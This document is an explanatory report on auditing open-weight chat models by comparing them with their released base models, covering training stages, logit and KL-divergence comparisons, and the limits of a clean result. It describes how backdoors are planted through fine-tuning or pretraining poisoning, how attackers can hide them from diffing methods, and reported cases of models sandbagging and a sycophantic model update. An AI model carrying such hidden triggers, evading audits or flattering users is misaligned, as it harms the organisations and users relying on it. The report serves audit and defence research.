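# Comparing a Developer's Chat Model with Its Own Released Base Model

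## Base models, chat models and the training between them

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Developers build one in two broad phases. The first, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The second, post-training, turns the base model into a chat model, which follows instructions and holds a conversation. (Versions that reason at length or operate software as agents count as chat models here too.)

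Some companies publish neither their base model nor their chat model, some publish only the chat model, and a few, including DeepSeek, publish both. When both are published, outsiders can compare them to study what post-training added. This comparison is most useful to an organization that has downloaded a foreign model, wants to run it on its own machines, and worries that someone trained it to misbehave in circumstances that ordinary testing would never cover.

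### How developers make a chat model

In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large amount of text and repeatedly adjust it to better predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the number of examples in the billions or trillions. The most fully documented case is *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model during training) for every stage. Its 32-billion-parameter model trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and similar material.

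The next stage is mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on a smaller, more selective dataset. For Olmo 3, the team used 100 billion tokens, with a large share of mathematics, code and question answering. They deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. They then trained it on another 100 billion tokens, including many long documents, so that it could handle longer inputs. The team released the resulting model as the base model, so a "base" model today has usually already seen a fair amount of chat-like text.

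Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect example conversations with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the recipe for OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor, and applied the training signal only to the assistant's side of each conversation, with the user's words as context.

Preference training takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of learning from supplied answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a method in which the model writes a group of answers to each question, and training rates each answer by how far its score lies above or below the group's average. A program can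 often check answers in mathematics and code, but for open-ended requests the score has to come from human preferences or from another model applying a rubric.

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of others. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an elaborate version. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, each with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then trained a single student model to match the next-token probabilities of more than ten of these specialists, using text the student had generated.

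The share of computing spent on post-training varies widely. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used about 2.66 million GPU-hours to pretrain V3, 119,000 to lengthen its context and only 5,000, or 0.2 percent of the total, for post-training. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* reported a post-training budget above 10 percent of the pretraining compute. Olmo 3 took about 47 days to pretrain and 9 to post-train on 1,024 GPUs, though the 9 days include trying out several settings. The team then ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which took roughly 12 percent as much GPU time as the initial pretraining run.

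Other developers start from somebody else's model, and later training can then take most of the compute. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 25,000 GPU-hours for the main phase of continued pretraining (further pretraining of an existing model), 17,000 for supervised fine-tuning and 763 for the final reinforcement learning run. Cursor, a coding-tool company, built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85 percent of the compute to additional training and reinforcement learning. There is some reason to expect reinforcement learning's share to keep growing. In experiments on small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best split gave reinforcement learning about 20 percent of the compute at 50 million parameters and 28 percent at 680 million.

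This matters to an auditor because part of the appeal of studying the difference between two models is that the difference should be small. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) argues that fine-tuning typically takes far less compute than pretraining and makes more targeted changes, so the changes should be easier to understand than the whole model. This is easy to believe for V3, at 0.2 percent, but much harder for a model like Composer 2.5. Compute is only a rough proxy for how much a model changes, since reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate sample answers and comparatively little to update the model.

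### Weights, activations and logits

A model splits the text "Which city is the capital of Norway?" into about eight tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into each list and then transforms the result. Both steps are arithmetic with a large set of numbers that stopped changing when training ended.

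Those stored numbers, called weights or parameters, are what an organization downloads, and they stay the same whatever the prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. They form a vector for each token at each layer, and changing Norway to Sweden in the prompt changes them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them to process any one token. It has 61 layers, and the input to each is a vector of 7,168 numbers per token.

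At the question mark, the model converts its last activation into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. DeepSeek-V4's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. To get probabilities, the software raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, and a chat model gave "Oslo" a logit of 2.89 and "Which" and "A" logits of zero. The exponentials are about 18, 1 and 1, so the probabilities are about 90, 5 and 5 percent. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

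Nobody writes a model's behavior into its weights by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. An auditor therefore can't look up a line in the weight file to find out what the model does when, for example, someone mentions Norway.

### The difference between the two models

Write $\theta$ for the full list of a model's weights. If the base and chat models have the same architecture, each weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and an auditor can subtract:

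$$\theta_{\text{chat}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \delta$$

Here $\delta$ (delta) is the list of changes, one number per weight. The equation holds by definition for any two models of the same shape, but it is informative only if the chat model was trained from that base model.

Even then, delta is a total. In the OLMo 2 rerun, supervised fine-tuning started from the end of mid-training, preference training started from the fine-tuned model, and two rounds of reinforcement learning followed, each starting where the previous stage stopped. So

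$$\delta = \delta_{\text{SFT}} + \delta_{\text{preference}} + \delta_{\text{RL1}} + \delta_{\text{RL2}}$$

and someone who holds only the two endpoints can't recover the four terms. Say supervised fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.58 and reinforcement learning pulls it back to 0.53. Delta records 0.03. The same 0.03 could have come from one small step, or from the two stages in the opposite order. With Olmo 3 an outsider can take the sum apart, because the team published the checkpoints in between.

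Delta also does not show the purpose of the changes. A training example that teaches politeness and one that teaches sabotage both make small numerical changes to many weights. Some of the changes have little to do with behavior. For example, DeepSeek trained V4 during post-training to tolerate storing many of its weights at 4-bit precision, and delta includes whatever adjustments this required.

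The choice of base checkpoint also matters. DeepSeek made V3.2 by pretraining a base checkpoint of an earlier model, V3.1-Terminus, on roughly 946 billion more tokens before post-training. An auditor who subtracted the older checkpoint would get a delta that mixes this additional pretraining with the post-training. A worse problem for the auditor is that anything planted before the base checkpoint is already in $\theta_{\text{base}}$, so the subtraction hides it.

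### One prompt, two kinds of answer

A chat model asked for the capital of Norway will say Oslo. A base model may well say Oslo too, but it may instead continue with "Which city is the capital of Sweden?", because questions like this often appear in lists of quiz questions on the web, or it may offer four multiple-choice options. All of these are good predictions of how such a document continues, and pretraining rewards only good predictions.

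Chat models avoid the ambiguity with a chat template, a fixed layout that wraps every message in special tokens. One marker opens the user's turn, another opens the assistant's, and others may close a turn or mark where the reasoning starts and ends. Post-training teaches the model to answer after the assistant marker. A base model has typically had little or no training on those markers. Evaluators instead make the prompt look like a document in which an answer comes next, usually by putting several solved examples before the real question. DeepSeek tested its V4 base models this way, with 5 examples for one general-knowledge benchmark and 25 for a benchmark of short factual questions.

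Chat templates complicate the comparison. If the auditor gives both models the same templated text, the base model receives unfamiliar markers, and some of the difference between the models will come from the format. If each model gets the format that suits it, the tokens differ and the auditor can't compare activations token by token. Dumas and colleagues suspected that template tokens might be one reason why a method that had worked elsewhere produced nothing interpretable on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

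The same researchers also showed that the change from base to chat can happen gradually. They replaced the layers of the Gemma base model, a few at a time, with the matching layers from the chat model. With half the layers replaced, the hybrid began to follow instructions but kept the base model's blunt style. When asked who had trained it, the hybrid named ChatGPT and OpenAI at early stages of replacement. It correctly named Gemma and Google only once the replacement reached roughly layers 20 to 25. The researchers guess that the chat layers supplied the idea of being a chatbot, and the remaining base layers turned this into the chatbot that web text mentions most.

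### Measuring how far two models disagree

Comparing single answers is crude, because software often picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and the same model can give two different answers. It is better to compare the probabilities themselves, and the standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a chat model's distribution $P$ and a base model's distribution $Q$ over the next token $i$, it is

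$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

Return to the question mark after "Norway". The chat model gives "Oslo", "Which" and "A" 90, 5 and 5 percent. Suppose the base model gives them 20, 50 and 30. Then

$$0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.20} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.50} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.30} \approx 1.35 - 0.12 - 0.09 \approx 1.15$$

The divergence is measured in nats because it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. The order of the models matters, and putting the base model first gives about 1.39 for the same numbers. In practice, an auditor computes the divergence at every token of many prompts, then either averages it or looks for spikes.

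Developers also use KL divergence during training. DeepSeek-V4's distillation trains the student to minimize a weighted sum of its KL divergences from the teachers. DeepSeek-V3.2's reinforcement learning uses a KL penalty to limit the model's drift from a reference model, although DeepSeek found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better for mathematics.

A large divergence isn't suspicious by itself. In the Norway example, the divergence is 1.15 nats only because the chat model has learned to answer questions.

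### Triggers, backdoors and the audit question

Suppose a software contractor uses a chat model to write code for many clients, and the code is sound for nearly all of them. When the project files name one client, say a regional water company, the model writes database code that leaves out a routine check on user input, and an attacker who knows about this can get in. The client's name is the trigger, the input feature that switches the behavior on. If somebody trained the model to do this, the behavior is a backdoor, a planted behavior that stays inactive without its trigger. A tester who never enters the water company's name will not see the backdoor.

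Chat models behave conditionally in many ways, and developers add much of this behavior openly. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to make a bomb but explain how to make cheese. *DeepSeek-V4* lists special tokens that, when they appear in the input, make the model do small side jobs, such as writing a title for the conversation or deciding whether a question needs a web search. Mechanically, this is very close to a backdoor. It differs in that DeepSeek documented it and it is harmless, but neither fact is stored in the weights.

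The organization that downloaded the model wants to know whether somebody planted a harmful behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. This is a narrower question than whether the model ever behaves differently on different inputs. The organization can run the model as often as it likes, read every weight and record every activation, but it doesn't have the training data, and it doesn't know the trigger or what the behavior would look like. If the developer also published the base model, the organization can also use delta, the difference between the two models.

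## The case for examining what post-training changed

An auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the planted behavior has very little to guide a search. Researchers who build tools for model diffing (comparing two related models to find what changed) think the base model helps a good deal. They argue that a difference is easier to search than a whole model, that much of the behavior people worry about appears during post-training, and that a shared architecture and tokenizer let an auditor compare the two models token by token. They also argue that post-training is a small change, but this is their shakiest claim, because developers now do far more post-training than they did when researchers first measured its effects.

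### Searching a difference instead of a model

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, point out that evaluations detect only what their designers built them to measure. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, explain that finding a subtle, conditional behavior requires finding the contexts where it appears, which may be rare or unanticipated. They mention two exercises that show how hard this is. In one, teams had to uncover 52 hidden biases, and some failed even after tens of hours. In the other, auditors had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and on which tests. They classified one of the five correctly.

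The base model gives an auditor a point of comparison. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* likens this approach to software, where people often try to understand a large program as a series of small changes instead of a million lines at once. When the chat model leaves an input check out of the water company's database code, the omission by itself looks like a common programming mistake. It looks much more suspicious if the base model reliably writes the check when continuing the same files.

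Google DeepMind tested whether access to the original model helps an AI agent find what changed in an altered version. The team altered a model so that its answers changed only under a chosen condition. For example, when a prompt mentioned an animal, the model indented Python code with two spaces instead of four, or the reverse. An agent that could question both versions almost always did better than one that could question only the altered version. In the animal case, the agent with both models noticed the indentation but missed the connection to animals, while the single-model agent reported that dogs and cats in the model's stories were all called Barnaby. In an earlier set of planted behaviors, the agents were also better at finding the behavior than its trigger.

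This setup was favorable because the planted behavior was almost the only difference between the two versions. A base model and a chat model differ in tone, format and willingness to answer on nearly every prompt, so odd indentation would be easy to overlook. Ordinary side effects of training can also hide a planted behavior. Kempf and colleagues compared Google's Gemma 2 9B chat model with a copy that some of the same researchers had earlier helped train to assume its user was female. Their two methods detected that the copy gave shorter, less detailed answers. Neither those methods nor Google DeepMind's agent detected the assumption, which never surfaced in the answers the two methods collected.

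### Behavior that appears in post-training

Post-training reinforces whatever scores well, which can differ from what the developer wanted. Dumas and colleagues list three concerning results: reward hacking (scoring well without properly doing the task), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deceptive alignment (behaving well in training to protect other goals). They concede in a footnote that base models probably show such behavior too, but expect post-training to change how often it appears and what triggers it. Developers also use post-training to add much of the behavior they want, including refusals and, in some Chinese models, political censorship.

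On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling it back four days later. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings from users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

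OpenAI's tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like it. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

A comparison might well have caught this. One of the methods that Kempf and colleagues tried gives two models the same 1,000 real user prompts, has another model list how each pair of answers differs, and groups the differences into general statements. They ran it on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found, among other undocumented changes, that the newer version used more tables, although nobody had written a test for tables. A count confirmed that tables appeared in 13.9 percent of the newer version's answers, up from 0.7 percent. On the old and new GPT-4o, the same method would probably have produced a statement such as "the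 new version praises the user's plans more often".

The example has two problems. First, the useful comparison would have been between the chat models before and after the April change, because that change would have been only one part of a much larger difference from the base model. Second, OpenAI already had a warning from its own testers and overrode it, so a list of differences would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

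GPT-4o's sycophancy is also very different from a backdoor. It needed no trigger, so ordinary prompts would have revealed it. And it arose by accident in post-training, whereas a saboteur can choose which stage of training to tamper with and might prefer an earlier one.

### The same text through both models

A base model and its chat model normally split a text into the same tokens and share a vocabulary, so the auditor can subtract one model's logits from the other's at every position:

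$$\Delta_v(x) = \ell^{\text{chat}}_v(x) - \ell^{\text{base}}_v(x)$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $v$ is a possible next token and $\ell$ is its logit. Activations line up in the same way, because each layer produces a vector of the same length in both models. If the models came from different developers, the twelfth token might be a whole word in one and half a word in the other, so this subtraction would not work.

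Subtracting the base model's logits from the chat model's reveals changes too small to show in a handful of answers. Suppose post-training raises the probability of some token from 0.01 percent to 1 percent. A tester who samples that position 50 times will more likely than not miss the token. But its logit has risen by about 4.6 relative to the rest, which the tester can measure with one pass through each model. Several tools build on this idea. Diff Mining collects the tokens whose logits rise most often, logit amplification exaggerates the difference to draw out rare behavior, and crosscoders are used to find concepts that appear in only one model's activations.

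All of this still depends on the text the auditor chooses. If the token's logit rises only when the water company's name appears, the text has to include that name, or something close enough to have some effect.

### How many tokens change

Fine-tuning usually costs much less than pretraining, so Kocher and colleagues hypothesize that its effects are subtle and "mostly reweight or refocus existing behaviors". A base model's training data already contains plenty of apologies, flattery and bad code, and on this view post-training mainly changes how likely the model is to produce each. If that is right, an auditor is looking for familiar behaviors that have become more or less common, which should be easier than looking for new ones.

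The classic evidence comes from Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, then checked where it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7 percent of the time and in its top three 92.2 percent of the time. Across three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, they reported that 5 to 7 percent of tokens ranked below third.

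Most of the tokens that changed were related to style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "sorry". Factual words, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dog breeds, mostly stayed the same. The two models also agreed more as an answer went on. Lin and colleagues then gave base models a fixed prompt with three example answers instead of post-training them. On their own test set, this matched or beat some of the chat models of the time. *Nudging* (2024) repeated the token comparison on larger models, including Llama-2-70b and Gemma-2-27b, and found that the base and chat models disagree more where the base model is uncertain.

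These numbers overstate how similar the two models are. The base model is given the chat model's answer up to each point, and an opening like "Thank you for asking! The" is enough context for even a base model to continue in the same style. Ranks also don't show how much probabilities changed. In the Norway example, "Oslo" was the base model's third choice at 20 percent and the chat model's first at 90 percent, but the 2023 method would still count it among the top three.

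### Reasoning models and heavier post-training

Llama 2 comes from a period when developers made most of their progress through bigger pretraining runs. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the shift since then toward large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model. The experiments so far mostly suggest that this shift does not change many more tokens, though one might expect it to.

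*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, using the trained models' answers to competition mathematics problems. The team measured disagreement at each token position with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence with a maximum of about 0.69 nats. The divergence was near zero at more than 83 percent of positions for the version trained with a method called DAPO, and at more than 98 percent for SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained version. Where the models did diverge, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three over 80 percent of the time. The main figures leave out each model's least likely tokens, where a rare behavior might appear, but the pattern held when the team estimated the full distributions.

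The team then let the base model write the answers but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two strongly disagreed. With DAPO, replacing 7.8 percent of tokens, or about 280 per answer, raised accuracy from 8 percent to over 44 percent, roughly the trained model's score. In the reverse test, putting 29 of the base model's tokens into each SimpleRL answer cut accuracy from about 25 percent to 8 percent. These results support the idea that the change is small, but they are not very reassuring to an auditor, because if 29 mostly plausible-looking tokens can ruin a mathematical argument, a few can leave a security check out of a program.

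Supervised fine-tuning changes a base model much more than reinforcement learning does. *Sparse but Critical* found disagreement throughout the answer when the team applied supervised fine-tuning to the same base model. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics problems by both methods. After reinforcement learning, the tokens the model wrote had moved an average of 0.98 places from their rank in the base model, compared with 10.6 after one version of supervised fine-tuning. On a single logic puzzle, 15 tokens shifted after reinforcement learning and 390 in a second fine-tuned version that reasons at length, though these are raw counts and a longer answer has more chances to differ. When asked to write a resignation email, this second version produced many words like "Wait" and "Alternatively",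 which it had picked up from another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems. *The Imitation Game* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning shifted far fewer tokens than supervised fine-tuning did.

In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured the disagreement between a base model and a reasoning model on text that the base model had written. About 8 percent of tokens accounted for most of the disagreement, usually early in the answer, where the model was choosing an approach. The base model had 0.6 billion parameters and the reasoning model had 8 billion, so some of the disagreement must come from the difference in size.

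These results count against the argument from compute. Reinforcement learning can use a lot of compute and change few tokens, while supervised fine-tuning often changes many tokens with little compute. Distillation makes compute an even worse guide to how much post-training changed, because it can copy with little compute what another model needed far more to learn. V3's post-training used very little compute, but according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* it transferred reasoning ability from DeepSeek-R1, a separate model, and the published cost covers only V3's official training run.

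Reinforcement learning can also favor tokens that the base model rated very unlikely. *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes a method that turned tokens with less than a 0.1 percent chance under the base model into the top choice, over ten times as often as the methods it was compared with. "Mostly reweights" therefore describes only some training methods, and an auditor usually can't check which one a developer used.

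Released models also combine these methods at a larger scale than most of the experiments did. For V3.2, DeepSeek used large amounts of reinforcement learning to train specialist models in mathematics, programming, search and other areas, then trained the final model on their output. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports thousands of further reinforcement learning steps. The final model probably resembles the fine-tuned models more than SimpleRL. Long answers also take more work to check. If 6 percent of the tokens in a 300-token reply have shifted, a person can read all 18. At DAPO's rate of up to 17 percent, a 4,000-token chain of reasoning could contain as many as 680 shifted tokens for a single prompt.

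The search argument still holds when the difference is large, because the base model remains a useful reference. But the auditor can no longer expect the difference to be small enough to go through piece by piece. For Cursor's Composer 2.5, studying what changed since Kimi K2.5 means studying most of the work that went into the model.

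## The case that the comparison cannot clear a model

Searching for suspicious differences between a chat model and its base works only if the base is clean. If an auditor finds nothing alarming and declares the chat model safe, they are assuming the base is clean, usually without any way to check.

Much of the research on catching backdoors by comparison openly assumes that the reference model is clean. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) assumes that an attacker fine-tuned the backdoor into an "originally benign base model". *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares a suspect model with a public one assumed to be clean. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) runs a clean model and a backdoored one on the same triggered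 prompts and attributes systematic differences to the backdoor, an inference that fails if the first model isn't clean.

Trusting the base model is reasonable when a stranger downloads a well-known model, poisons it and uploads the result, because the stranger had no part in making the base. But DeepSeek made both V3 and V3-Base, so an auditor who distrusts DeepSeek has no obvious reason to trust one more than the other.

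### Behavior that both models share

Suppose somebody planted the water company behavior during pretraining. Write $\theta_{\text{clean}}$ for the weights the base model would otherwise have had, and $b$ for the change that the poisoned text made. Then

$$\theta_{\text{base}} = \theta_{\text{clean}} + b, \qquad \theta_{\text{chat}} = \theta_{\text{clean}} + b + \delta$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

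$$\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}} = \delta$$

The planted change $b$ cancels out of the comparison, however large it is. The auditor would need $\theta_{\text{clean}}$ to recover $b$, but probably nobody trained that model.

The same thing happens with outputs. Say that once the water company's name appears, both models leave out the input check with probability 90 percent. The KL divergence at that point in the code is

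$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.9} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} = 0$$

The chat model and its base may differ much more in how likely they are to open with a polite sentence than in how likely they are to write code with a security hole, so an auditor who sorts tokens by divergence will find the polite opening at the top of the list and the security hole at the bottom.

The auditor in this example happened to include the trigger, and the comparison still showed nothing wrong. The comparison may even do some harm. Someone reading the code without the base model's output beside it might wonder about the missing check, but an auditor who sees that the base model omits it too will probably attribute the omission to bad coding practices in the web training data.

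A reader of *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*, a post about the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, made this argument about political censorship in Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. If the suspect and the reference both censor a topic, the reader wrote, "the difference cancels". The reader considered using references from several model families and trusting only a difference that appears against most of them. This would filter out the quirks of any one reference, but it would also hide a real problem that most of them share. The post also reports a weaker signal with a Llama reference for a Qwen suspect. Scores on trigger prompts were 3 or 4 standard deviations above those on ordinary prompts, instead of roughly 7 to 10.

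The argument depends on both models carrying the behavior equally. If the chat model omits the check 90 percent of the time, the divergence is about 0.23 nats when the base model omits it 60 percent of the time, and about 3.8 nats when the base model omits it only 1 percent of the time. Dumas and colleagues expect post-training to change how often a behavior appears and what triggers it, which would leave a difference for the comparison to detect. Post-training had this effect in at least one experiment. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in pretraining that rarely fired until clean supervised fine-tuning taught the model the chat format.

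Cancellation can therefore be incomplete. This does little to make a clean result more reliable, because the gap between the models is largest on triggered text and the auditor doesn't know the trigger. It also makes a positive result harder to interpret. An auditor who stumbled on the trigger in that experiment would see the chat model misbehave but the base model rarely do so, and would wrongly blame post-training.

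### A reference from the same developer

System administrators check for tampering by comparing an installed program with a trusted copy. The check works because the attacker who altered the program couldn't also alter the copy. If the same party supplied both, a match would show only that the party had been consistent.

A developer's base model is a reference of this second kind. The developer chose the pretraining data, which checkpoint to call the base, and whether to release it. A dishonest developer could plant a behavior before that checkpoint, or insert it later and publish the altered checkpoint as the base. It could also withhold the base of any model that a comparison would expose. Publishing a base is therefore weak evidence, because the developer may be honest, or anything it planted may already be in both models.

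The base model can be a bad reference even if the developer is honest. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used about 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. An outsider could try to slip that many documents into a web crawl without the developer noticing.

### What follows from finding nothing

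It is easy to slide between three claims:

1. The auditor compared the models and found nothing.
2. Nobody added a hidden behavior in post-training.
3. The model is safe to run.

A comparison can find nothing even when someone has added a behavior to the model. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to bring up whales when a code string appeared in the prompt. They then ran methods that compare weights, activations or output probabilities. Each method ranks about 72,600 words by how strongly the comparison points to them. Diff Mining, which uses output probabilities, ranked a whale word first. The team then trained another version, penalizing it for giving whale words any appreciable probability when the code string was absent. This version still had the backdoor, but the highest-ranked whale word fell to 8,582nd place.

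The strongest method based on weights still ranked a whale word first for that version. When the team trained only the parts of the network that this method doesn't examine, its highest-ranked whale word fell to 261st, while Diff Mining again had one at the top. No single method worked against both tricks, and an attacker might be able to combine them. But the penalty required the attacker to guess which words an auditor would look for, so other traces could remain.

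These tests were also easier than a real audit. Between 20 and 50 percent of the fine-tuning examples carried the backdoor, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test a few poisoned examples mixed into a large, legitimate post-training run. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that training on one narrow subject leaves strong, readable biases in activations, and warns that models trained this way may be poor stand-ins for chat-trained models. A method that catches most test backdoors could therefore do much worse on a released chat model.

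A model may still be unsafe even if post-training added no backdoor. The base model may already contain one, and a model without any backdoor may write insecure code or flatter its users.

If the base model had no hidden behavior and nobody added one in post-training, then nobody planted one in the chat model. But the comparison provides no evidence that the base model had none. A clean result alone shows only that these methods, on this text, would miss any hidden behavior added in post-training.

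### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented to illustrate how informative a clean result could be. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of having a planted hidden behavior. If it has one, there is a 70 percent chance that somebody inserted it in post-training and a 30 percent chance that it dates from pretraining. The comparison detects 40 percent of the behaviors inserted in post-training and none of those from pretraining, and it never raises a false alarm.

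In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such models, 50 have a hidden behavior, 35 of them from post-training and 15 from pretraining. The comparison catches 14 of the 35 and misses the other 21, along with all 15 from pretraining. That leaves 986 models with a clean result, of which 36 have a hidden behavior. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of a hidden behavior from 5 percent to 36/986, or about 3.7 percent.

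In general, let $p$ be the prior chance of a hidden behavior, $s$ the chance that it came from post-training and $d$ the chance of detecting it if it did. Then

$$P(\text{hidden behavior} \mid \text{clean result}) = \frac{p\,(1 - s d)}{1 - p s d}$$

If detection is perfect, so that $d = 1$, the comparison catches all 35, and 15 of the remaining 965 models have a hidden behavior, or about 1.6 percent. Better tools can't lower this figure, because all 15 behaviors date from pretraining. The chance that a model has a behavior planted in pretraining rises slightly after a clean result, from 1.50 to 1.55 percent, because that result rules out some of the alternatives.

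The result is sensitive to $s$. If only 20 percent of hidden behaviors came from post-training, the comparison in this example would lower the probability of a hidden behavior from 5 percent to 4.6 percent, and a perfect comparison would lower it to 4.0 percent. A saboteur who expects auditors to compare the two models has a reason to act before post-training, which would lower $s$ for the developers that auditors worry about most.

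### What a positive finding is worth

Defenders of the comparison can accept all of this and still run it. Lowering the risk from 5 percent to 3.7 percent removes about a quarter of it, and the comparison takes little effort relative to the harm of deploying a sabotaged model. A second method with the same detection rate would lower the risk to about 2.8 percent if its misses were unrelated to the first one's. In practice the misses will overlap, since a well-hidden behavior is hard for every method to detect. An attacker who has to avoid post-training also gives up the stage at which a developer has the most direct control over how the model answers.

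The better reply is that a comparison can be worth running for what it might find. An alarm in the example proves that there is a hidden behavior, but only because the example allows no false alarms. Suppose the comparison wrongly flags 2 percent of clean models. That adds about 19 false alarms to the 14 real finds, so an alarm raises the chance of a hidden behavior from 5 percent to a little over 40 percent. A clean result still lowers that chance by little more than one percentage point.

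Even 2 percent is probably optimistic for a raw list of differences. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* argues that existing comparisons of a fine-tuned model with its base fail to isolate the unusual changes that auditors want. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts as their backdoored ones, triggers included, but with normal answers. For one backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, the words that revealed it ranked just as high in the control. Those words reflected a change in how the model refuses, which training produces in almost any chat model.

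A positive finding is strong because the auditor can confirm it. If a comparison points to the water company, the auditor can ask the chat model for the same code under that name and under fifty others, and see whether the input check is missing only for the water company. This test doesn't use the base model, so it doesn't matter whether the base was clean. No similar test can confirm a clean result, because the auditor would have to try every possible input.

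A finding can be useful even when the trigger stays unknown. Haselhorst and colleagues examined Llama 2 models that other researchers had trained to obey harmful requests whenever a memorized string of characters followed them. Their method couldn't recover the string, but requests about explosives, cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons scored roughly 4 to 6 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, so an auditor would have known something was wrong with how the model refused.

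The base model can also help with monitoring after the audit. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, find the directions in which fine-tuning changed a model most, measure how strongly ordinary traffic lines up with them, and flag any input outside the normal range. In eight of nine backdoor setups, this flagged at least 93 percent of triggered completions the first time they appeared, with false alarms on fewer than 1 percent of ordinary inputs. Using the chat model's weights alone, results ranged from perfect to nearly random. In an audit before deployment, they note, the method can't detect a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the test text. A monitor can flag the trigger when it appears in use, but it can detect only behavior that fine-tuning introduced.

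## Which Chinese developers publish base and intermediate checkpoints

An auditor can compare a chat model with its base only if the developer has published the base. Several Chinese companies have published base models, including some very large ones. But three of the strongest Chinese models of 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, came out without base models.

| Developer | Chat model | Matching base | Date | Intermediate checkpoints |
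|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, V3-0324 | V3-Base | Dec 2024 | None |
| DeepSeek | R1, R1-0528 | V3-Base | Dec 2024 | R1-Zero, from a separate reinforcement learning run |
| DeepSeek | V3.1, V3.1-Terminus | V3.1-Base | Aug 2025 | None |
| DeepSeek | V3.2-Exp, V3.2 | V3.2-Exp-Base | Sep 2025 | None |
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash (preview and 0731) | V4-Flash-Base | Apr 2026 | None |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro (preview and 0813) | V4-Pro-Base | Apr 2026 | None |
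| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash (0909 and 1017) | None | Sep 2026 | None |
| Moonshot AI | K2-Instruct, K2-Instruct-0905, K2-Thinking | K2-Base | Jul 2025 | None |
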